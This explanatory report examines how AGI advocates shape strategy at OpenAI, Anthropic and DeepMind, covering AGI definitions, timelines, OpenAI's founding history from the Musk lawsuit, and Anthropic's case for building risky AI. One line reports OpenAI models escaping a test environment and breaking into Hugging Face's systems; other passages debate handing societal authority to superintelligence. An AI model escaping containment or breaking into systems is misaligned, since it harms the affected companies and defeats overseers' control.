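# How AGI advocates influence strategy and the pace of development inside AI companies

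## What an AGI advocate is, and where AGI advocates disagree

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual or economically valuable work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, notes that several AI companies have stated that they intend to build it. An AGI advocate is someone inside an AI company who thinks AGI can come soon enough to plan for, and who wants the company to organise itself around that prospect. AGI advocates work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and to a lesser degree at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some want to hurry AGI, some took the job to make it safe, and a fair number want both. An AGI sceptic thinks that AGI is distant, that nobody has defined it properly, or that it is the wrong goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that it is the wrong goal.

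### What counts as AGI

Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in an article on military technology. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Neither man provided a test for whether a system qualifies as AGI.

The best-known definition of AGI is in the Charter that OpenAI published in 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Position* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind liked that this definition concerns what a system can do rather than how it does it. But they objected that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear economic value. They also objected that a system produces economic value only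 once it is deployed, so a legal ban on deployment would keep a capable system from counting as AGI.

Morris and colleagues rate a system on generality (how many tasks it can do) and performance (how well it does them, compared with adults who have the relevant skill). An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everybody. To earn a level as a general system, a machine must reach it on most cognitive tasks; physical tasks are optional. They rated the 2023 version of ChatGPT Emerging. They thought that "Competent AGI" fitted most older definitions, and that OpenAI's threshold of replacing labour fitted "Virtuoso AGI", two levels up. Whether someone calls a machine AGI can therefore depend on their definition, even when the facts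 about the machine are not in dispute.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, and he ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Within a week, Jensen Huang, the CEO of Nvidia, which makes the chips OpenAI used to train the model, also declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

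Brockman's claim is unproven by the Charter's definition, which calls for evidence about work. Astra passed 42.6 per cent of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a higher figure for the exam, 59.3 per cent. Neither figure shows whether Astra "outperforms" people, because a pass rate doesn't compare the two, and even a much better score would not show it. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three tests of this kind and found the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession. AI is still improving quickly at paid work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that the share of freelance projects the best model could complete unaided rose from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent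 in under eight months. The later figure is for Anthropic's Fable 5, and the comparison predates Astra.

There is a fair case for rating Astra Competent on DeepMind's scale, but only a weak one for Virtuoso. The rating depends on the minimum level a system reaches across most tasks, so Astra's 97.6 per cent on a set of research-level mathematics problems does little to raise its rating if it is weaker at office work.

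ARC Prize, a foundation that builds puzzle-like tests of learning, uses another definition: the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. With the second set-up and its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize still wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because its puzzles have fixed rules and closed goals. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model impressive but expected it to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

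Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chairman, uses a different test for AGI. He would give an AI only the science known before 1901 and see whether it could work out by itself what Einstein published in 1905. Astra can't take this test because it learned from modern text. In October 2026, when the system Brockman calls AGI was already on sale, Hassabis estimated that AGI was two to three years away, as 程 (2026) reported in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*.

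An estimate like that, of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, is called a timeline. Hassabis estimated five to ten years for a long time, and three to five in early 2026. Timelines differ a good deal even between close colleagues. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, two researchers who had read much the same evidence gave timelines for key milestones that differed by a factor of two or three.

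Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every field. The top level of the DeepMind scale, a general system that outperforms everyone, is close to it. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing a growing share of the work of building its successors, so that each advance speeds up the next. People who expect it tend to have short timelines and to worry that superintelligence will come soon after AGI.

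### Five claims that travel together

"Believing in AGI" usually covers five claims: that AGI is feasible, that it is near, that it is desirable, that it is dangerous, and that the believer's own company should build it. Some people think AGI is feasible but not near, others think it is near but not desirable, and so on through the list.

Someone can believe AGI is feasible without believing it is near, or believe it is near without thinking it desirable. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch, was interim chief executive of OpenAI for about three days in November 2023. In a later interview with Segan, *Emmett Shear on AI's culture wars*, he said he expected language models to lead to human-level intelligence eventually, but thought it was still a long way off, since people readily imagine a mind behind anything that talks. He said the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks AGI is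 close and would probably kill everyone.

A person can also welcome AGI and see little danger in it. Shear describes people who expect AI to level off at roughly human intelligence because each further step gets harder. They reason that humans are not very dangerous, so a machine about as clever as a human would not be either. Shear replies that nobody has ever tried to go beyond that level, and that there is no obvious reason to expect the problem to get harder at exactly that point.

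Jacob Coxon rejected the last step, from "dangerous" to "we should build it". He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, writing of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI also separates the last claim from the others in its Charter. It argues that it must be at the cutting edge to have any influence, but it also promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first.

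### Shear's grid

Shear sorts people by whether they think AI will change the world or is a technology much like others, and by whether they think its development should speed up or slow down. The table groups people by these two views, and adds Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Coxon to Shear's examples.

| | Speed up | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate impact | Marc Andreessen and other techno-optimists | Critics who would regulate AI as they would regulate Facebook |
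| World-changing impact | The original effective accelerationists; Scott Bessent | Eliezer Yudkowsky; Emmett Shear; Jacob Coxon |

Andreessen is a technology investor. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as an online movement that welcomed superintelligence even if it displaced humanity. Outsiders tend to group them together because both want speed. Shear thinks this is a mistake, since Andreessen's side wants to go fast because it does not expect anything so drastic to happen. The early accelerationists had far more in common with Yudkowsky, who in 2001 was urging people on a mailing list to build a "machine god". They agreed with the later Yudkowsky about what superintelligence might do to people, but disagreed about whether that would be bad. The e/acc label later lost most of its meaning when investors who simply liked technology adopted it.

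Some people still hold the original view. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI researchers off the record, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 about one who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge after AGI. Sun did not think this worry was common inside the companies.

Bessent is in the same square as the accelerationists, but for different reasons. He opposes a pause because he thinks China would not pause, and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". The square therefore includes both people who want to preserve American power and people who are relaxed about the end of human power.

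Other people fit the grid badly because it sorts them by what they want the whole field to do, not by what they do at work while the field carries on. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Hubinger publicly backed Coxon's warning and admitted that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", but stayed at the company. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in the same week that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Both belong in the bottom right by opinion, yet they are helping to build AGI.

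During his years as chief AI scientist at Meta, Yann LeCun doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence. He doubted the method more than the goal, so even "moderate impact" describes his view only roughly. Many critics also want caution for reasons unrelated to AGI. Sun lists unions worried about jobs, social conservatives alarmed by AI companions, and environmentalists fighting data centres, all of whom could want the same rules even if they thought AGI was a fantasy.

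Someone can therefore be an AGI advocate, a safety advocate, or both. Hubinger and Pachocki are both. An accelerationist at an AI company may be only an AGI advocate, and a union official campaigning for tougher oversight of AI may be only a safety advocate.

### Whether to hand decisions to AI

In November 2026, AGI advocates argued publicly over whether people should let a superintelligence that works as intended make decisions for them, a question the grid leaves out. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They argue that people ought to drive less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. By the same logic, once AI demonstrably cures diseases or prevents disasters better than any human, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational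 and perhaps unethical.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" society would want to turn decisions over to AI. His 2024 essay imagined, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. The car analogy supports the first idea much more than the second. Anyone can count crashes, but people disagree about what a good distribution of resources would be, so no track record could show that an AI does this better.

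Rivals objected without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted people to keep agency over the future, in line with OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, which requires powerful systems to stay under human control. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the expectation of a handover was extremely common in AI safety circles, but that not everybody there thinks it would be good. Much of the quarrel comes from that difference between expecting a handover and wanting one. Some of it is also political. Mills found AI leaders privately worried that such talk adds to the backlash against the industry.

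Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Mills also quoted Amodei saying there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if that meant worse decisions.

Schock's *Deepmind* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind's Gemini models, thinks no benchmark will ever establish AGI, and that the sign of it will be people leaving decisions to AI products. By that definition, AGI involves people handing over some decisions.

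### Where a company sets its pace

Beliefs about AGI change the speed of development only when they change a decision. Five kinds of decision matter most.

- Compute allocation. Chips are scarce, and a company has to divide them between training, experiments, safety research and paying customers. At Google DeepMind, AI agents now direct part of the computing power themselves, planning and evaluating experiments for the next Gemini.
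- Starting a training run, or stopping one. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors in Texas, its largest run so far. It also paused parts of its frontier development after its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- Internal use. A model can speed up research long before the public sees it. OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training, and days after Astra's release it revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.
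- Release. OpenAI delayed Astra for extra safety tests when it found that the model's hacking abilities might reach the "critical" level in its own safety rules, and then gave access to a limited set of organisations first. This was largely the company's own choice: review before release is voluntary in the United States and does not exist in Europe, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.
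- Lobbying. Companies help to write the limits they will later work under. Hassabis has said that regulating now, before anyone fully understands the technology, would be a mistake. Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, in the same week that its chief scientist was warning about the speed of the race.

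## How a belief about AGI became strategy at OpenAI

Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others. He left the board in 2018 and later sued, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission. The lawsuit made the founders' private emails, texts and notes public, so OpenAI's early years are an unusually well-documented case of people acting on a belief about AGI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* gathers many of the emails, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the trial exhibits. The record has gaps because both parties picked documents that helped them and the founders discussed a good deal by phone.

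### A mission that recruits believers

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before.

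A month later Altman proposed a laboratory that would "create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology. Researchers would get shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. By October, The Verge reports, he had added a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. The plan depended on the premise that AGI was coming whatever anyone did. Someone who doubted that would have had only the usual commercial reasons to care which company built it first.

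The founders used the mission to recruit. Musk wrote that the "whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract top talent, and he acknowledged in his draft that OpenAI would pay less than its competitors. One founding researcher, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, while OpenAI started its founding team on $175,000. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone on the team counteroffers. The next day OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore other offers. The raise did not close the gap, so OpenAI still had to rely on the mission, which favoured people who took AGI seriously enough to accept lower pay.

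Publishing research also helped OpenAI hire. Sutskever told his colleagues that sharing everything was the right policy for now "for recruitment purposes", but that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind warned Musk in January 2016 that giving AI away would not solve the safety problem and could be dangerous.

### The bet on scale

At first Sutskever thought computing power was secondary. In February 2016 he told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, and that ideas come from top people. By June 2017 he attributed 95 per cent of progress to running big experiments quickly. Researchers had just learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of processors, which let them run one a hundred times larger in about the same time. A laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times bigger than before to compete.

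In July 2017 he sent Musk and Brockman the full argument, under the heading "The business of building AGI":

1. Neural networks are among the earliest and simplest ideas in AI, and they had turned out to be right. They had only lacked fast enough hardware.
2. Breakthroughs tend to come from models that take 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose the thread when experiments run longer. Faster hardware fits a bigger model into those days.
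3. Hardware for neural networks would get ten times faster every year for four or five years.
4. In as little as four years, an overnight experiment could use enough computing power to produce AGI, given the right algorithm. Researchers would find the algorithm within another two to four years.

Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should expand from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He also concluded that it should grow from 55 people to 200 by January 2020 and get exclusive access to better chips. He thought AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware.

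The fourth step is the weakest. Sutskever listed several ideas that nobody had yet, such as how to build a curious system or one that discovers deep causes, and he trusted, based on history, that someone would find them. He also predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved" and AI would prove a long-standing theorem and consistently win programming contests. None of that had happened by July 2020. The hardware estimate was also far too low. OpenAI eventually committed to spending $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to GeekWire.

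Brockman was right that more computing power would keep making AI more capable, even though OpenAI's approach changed. In early 2018 he still expected to reach AGI through self-play, in which programs improve by competing with each other in a simulated world. OpenAI was using self-play to train a bot for the video game Dota 2, but the company's best-known systems turned out to be language models.

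Results from the game project also strengthened the belief about AGI that had justified buying the computers. In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, relayed Altman's account that the bot's sharp improvement was making staff worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought.

### More money than donors would give

Musk had told his co-founders to announce a $1 billion funding commitment, saying that a much smaller figure would sound "hopeless" next to Google or Facebook, and had promised to cover whatever others did not. Donations fell far short of that amount. Musk gave less than $45 million and the other donors together gave more than $90 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024). At the trial, Musk put his contribution at $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg's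 *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

Computing power was expensive for a non-profit. Laboratories inside cloud companies did not have to pay market rates for server time (Fortune, 2019), but OpenAI did unless it could negotiate a discount. It got cheap computing first from Amazon and then from Microsoft. In 2017 it asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers for the Dota project. According to court filings reported by GeekWire, a Microsoft executive replied that he would not "take a complete bath" to win the business. OpenAI then went to Google, even though its founders had set out to beat that company.

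By November 2017 Brockman thought OpenAI might need up to $150 million for 2018 alone, and the founders expected to raise $10 billion eventually. According to Brockman's notes, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk's reaction was that donors would see that number and "run to the hills". The founders considered selling a digital currency to raise the money, but dropped the plan after members of the safety team objected and Musk withdrew his support.

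In January 2018, Brockman described how OpenAI could raise the money it needed. He said that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might really arrive within ten years, and that those people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

### Who would control AGI

The founders agreed in 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, and Musk's wealth manager registered one that September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. But the founders could not agree on who would control it. One proposed split gave Musk 51.2 per cent and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01 per cent each. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that his influence would shrink to about a quarter as the board grew.

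On September 20 Brockman and Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman that they had been wrong to go along with Musk's terms. The terms gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", they wrote, and OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk had argued that their freedom to quit would restrain him. They answered that the company would matter more than any individual once it was on track to AGI, so quitting would achieve little. Musk called the email "the final straw" and stopped the talks. Altman later testified that when the founders discussed succession, Musk said maybe he should pass control to his children (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

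Two people risked losing their biggest funder over the control of a technology that did not exist, which looks like good evidence of sincere belief, though they also had ordinary reasons to refuse Musk's terms. That same month Brockman asked himself in his notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and wrote that accepting the terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and "the economics", according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that his stake was worth almost $30 billion by the time of the trial.

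OpenAI objects that Musk's lawyers quoted the notes selectively. The longer extracts from November 2017 do show that Brockman had scruples, since he wrote that converting OpenAI to a for-profit company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". In the September email, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of money in two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control. They compared themselves to AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. Both money and concern about control influenced them, and by September both gave them reason to refuse Musk.

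Musk then proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose car sales could pay for the research. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018.

### The promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to help, rather than race, a rival that was "value-aligned", safety-conscious and close to building AGI. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter does not say who decides whether a rival is value-aligned, and it gives nobody outside the company power to enforce the promise.

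A company that sees a rival about to win normally speeds up. Promising to slow down instead makes sense if a rushed finish is worse than losing, as Brockman had argued in a January email. He wanted to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, adapting a Cold War slogan to mean that OpenAI would not risk destroying the world to win a close race. In the same email, he called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" in a plan for raising money and hiring hundreds of people. The clause was therefore useful for fundraising and hiring, even to someone who never expected to carry it out.

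The stated purpose of the promise stayed the same for years. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still presented the promise as a way to avoid a race in the late stages of AGI development. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's principles of April 2026 no longer included it.

### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, with the original non-profit in control. OpenAI (2019) explained that it had to "scale much faster than we'd planned" and would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. For example, if somebody invested $10 million and their share of the profits reached $3 billion, they would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get the rest.

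The rules were meant to keep investors from steering the company. Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote when the investors' interests conflicted with the mission. A term sheet from August 2018 advised investors to treat their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play "in a post-AGI world". Altman told Musk that month that he would probably take no equity. He added that if OpenAI were going to build something valuable other than AGI, "maybe I'd want equity then".

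TechCrunch reported doubts that the structure was "limited" in anything but name. Musk's wealth manager, reading the 2018 term sheet, thought it was a "pretty plain vanilla" for-profit. In July 2019 Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, noted that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies and doubted that it constrained much. The figures support her doubt. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that by early 2023 Microsoft was aiming for a $92 billion return on about $13 billion, or about seven times its investment, though each investor negotiated its own cap.

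A cap this high costs an investor nothing unless the company becomes one of the most valuable in history, so an investor who doubted AGI could easily accept it. The founders, if they believed their own forecasts, were reserving most of the proceeds for the public. In their draft announcement, they expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than they would owe investors and employees. These different expectations allowed both sides to agree to the same contract.

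### Microsoft's money and the products that followed

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, largely because it feared that Google was ahead. In return, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. That October, Altman said OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably" (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI will need more capital than any non profit has ever raised*).

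The investment gave Microsoft power over OpenAI's major decisions, which needed approval from a majority of the investors, weighted by how much they had put in. Microsoft had put in 85 per cent. GeekWire points out that this gave it an effective veto over changes to the company's structure and over any merger. In a draft announcement four months earlier, OpenAI had offered to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing. OpenAI could still have stopped competing and helped such a rival, but it could no longer merge with one unless Microsoft agreed.

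The same draft described a company that developed new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make money only after it had created safe AGI, though it allowed for licensing in the meantime. OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3 in June 2020 and licensed the model exclusively to Microsoft that September. Altman defended the licence in a text to Musk, saying that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft seemed the way to get the money with the least compromise.

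In February 2021, while negotiating a further investment of up to $2 billion, Altman told Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". By 2022 the goal that people at OpenAI mentioned most was $100 million in revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice-president. Altman had told staff that Microsoft needed to see that figure to justify its next investment, of as much as $10 billion, so OpenAI now had to sell its current model to fund the next one.

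### Early disputes over caution

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers called the delay a publicity stunt and complained that outsiders could not check the danger. But the decision was consistent with OpenAI's Charter, where it had said ten months before the announcement that it expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing.

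OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and charged customers to use it. This let the company cut off anyone who abused the model. It also gave OpenAI a product to sell, so it is hard to tell how much of the secrecy was motivated by caution.

OpenAI's announcements document both releases, but less is on record about the arguments behind them. The journalist Karen Hao reported that Altman described rival groups to staff: one for exploratory research, one for safety, and one that wanted to move like a start-up. Her book *Empire of AI* (2025), which draws on interviews with many current and former employees, also describes safety researchers around Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research chief, resisting how fast the company wanted to release GPT-3. Hao attributes the description of the groups to Altman's own words, but her account of the dispute relies more on unnamed sources, some of whom had taken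 sides.

Amodei left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he said they left because of a disagreement about how to develop AI safely and whether to trust the people in charge. He denied the common claims that they left over the Microsoft deal or over selling GPT-3, pointing out that he had worked on GPT-3 and its commercialisation himself. He has an interest in this account, since Anthropic also sells its models, but it fits the record better than a simple split between safety and commerce. The departure also gave OpenAI a serious competitor. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that without the companies' rivalry, the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly.

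### What an ordinary company would have done

At the 2026 trial, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had filed his suit against OpenAI too late. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reported that the judge then dismissed the case. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or what drove the company's choices.

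Belief in AGI is not necessary to explain many of those choices. Any ambitious AI company in 2017 would have wanted the best researchers and more chips. Google and Facebook were already scaling up, as Sutskever pointed out. A start-up with large computing bills would look for a cloud partner, and the partner would want revenue. Microsoft did not have to share the founders' belief to invest. It did so even though its head of AI research had seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI" on a visit to OpenAI.

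The belief explains the size and timing of the bet much better. An organisation with about a hundred employees and no product was planning to raise $10 billion. Brockman and Sutskever justified that sum with the prospect of AGI within ten years, where an ordinary start-up would have pointed to customers or a market forecast. Founders do exaggerate to raise money, and Sutskever's private email of July 2017 containing his forecast went to his largest donor, so it was partly a funding request. But OpenAI also organised its research around the forecast, and kept increasing the size of its experiments for years before it had much to sell.

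The Charter clause and the profit cap are the hardest to explain without a belief in AGI. An ordinary company has no reason to plan to help a rival, or to decide who gets the profits beyond a hundredfold return. A cynic could dismiss both because they were good publicity and required no sacrifice at the time. Altman's decision to take no equity is harder to dismiss, because he gave up something valuable and said he might reconsider if AGI stopped looking likely. In 2022 he told Musk that he still had no equity.

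*Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* quotes a letter in which Altman later explained why OpenAI was dropping the cap. He wrote that the cap had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but made less sense in a world with many AGI companies. If that was the real reason, OpenAI adopted the cap because of a belief about AGI and dropped it when that belief changed. But investors in OpenAI's two most recent funding rounds had reportedly also won the right to take back tens of billions of dollars if the company did not shed its non-profit controls in time.

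## The case for building a technology one thinks dangerous

Anthropic's founders thought powerful AI could do catastrophic harm, and in 2021 they started another company to build it. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, finds this absurd. According to Outlook Business, he complained that Anthropic compares AI to nuclear weapons and warns that recursive self-improvement could end humanity, only to "race ahead anyway".

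Anthropic has called its position "a calculated bet", in a passage that kouteiheika, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quoted in order to mock it. The reasoning behind the bet has five premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. How dangerous it is depends on who builds it and how.
3. A company has to be at the frontier to influence how others build it.
4. We are more careful than our rivals.
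5. By taking part, we remove more risk than we add by speeding up the field.

Altman had already relied on the first two premises in 2015, when he wanted someone other than Google to get to AGI first. The conclusion depends on the last premise, because someone could accept the other four and still think that one more company at the frontier does more harm than good.

### Somebody will build it anyway

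In 2021 this argument was hard to dispute, because Google and OpenAI already had large laboratories and Anthropic could not have stopped them by staying out. There are more developers now, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies from the United States, China and Europe. Anthropic still reasons this way. In February 2026, when it dropped a promise to halt training under certain conditions, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026).

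But every competitor can make the same argument that "somebody will build it anyway." Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, suspects that staff at three rival laboratories all do. If each company builds the technology because the others will, that prediction partly describes their own choices.

In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) rejects the view that careful companies must stop, because one company can't end the race by leaving it. He would prefer a global pause. If nobody can arrange one, he wants careful companies to be in front so that they can use their lead for alignment research just before superintelligence arrives, since a company that had already stopped would have no lead to use.

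Geoffrey Irving (2026) thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving proposes that a company stop its capability research, move those staff to alignment and product work, and start training again if nobody else pauses. The company would lose some of its lead, but it would test the premise. Irving doesn't think companies could easily agree to each pause if the others do, because they seldom act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals.

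The premise also gets weaker as the company grows. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A company that size can change the race in ways a start-up can't. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is unsure whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life because you would do it more safely than the competition, but he is certain that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances. Amodei would answer that he is trying to do that with his proposals for slowing the whole field.

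### It matters who builds it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to comparing building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and tests. The risk of losing control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is going on inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong.

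Today's models offer some support for this. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long attack on the company, grants that Anthropic's models are obviously better aligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways.

Superintelligence might be different, because if nobody knows how to align it, even the most careful company will fail. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence supports the complaint.

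Care makes the most difference when alignment is moderately hard. If it is easy, careless companies will manage it too, and if it is impossible at the current pace, nobody will. The strength of the premise therefore depends on how likely the middle case is, and people inside Anthropic disagree about that. Amodei says that in the worst case, Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. For that to help, the company would have to recognize the danger in time and then act against its investors' interests.

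### Influence requires a place at the frontier

Amodei calls his theory of influence the "race to the top", in which Anthropic gets companies to compete on safety and good practice spreads in three ways. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible behaviour attracts talented staff, which pushes other companies to match it. When Anthropic publishes detailed analyses of risk, the public can better oversee the industry.

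Amodei gives an example from hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is the chief executive's own account, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. But CA23, which was not written to flatter the company, also says that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

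Bad practices can spread in the same way. The Future of Life Institute reports that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed their bans on military uses and sought defence partnerships. That doesn't prove that any of them copied another, but it doesn't look like a race to the top.

Anthropic has changed its view of how close to the frontier a company needs to be. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), the company explained that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. Because it did not want to speed up progress, it waited to release Claude until the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. But Ellen notes that Anthropic also pitched investors a model ten times more capable.

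*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) divides the history into three stages. In this account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually people there came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement. Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led one of its research infrastructure teams, was not there for the first two stages, but the 2023 document fits his description of the second.

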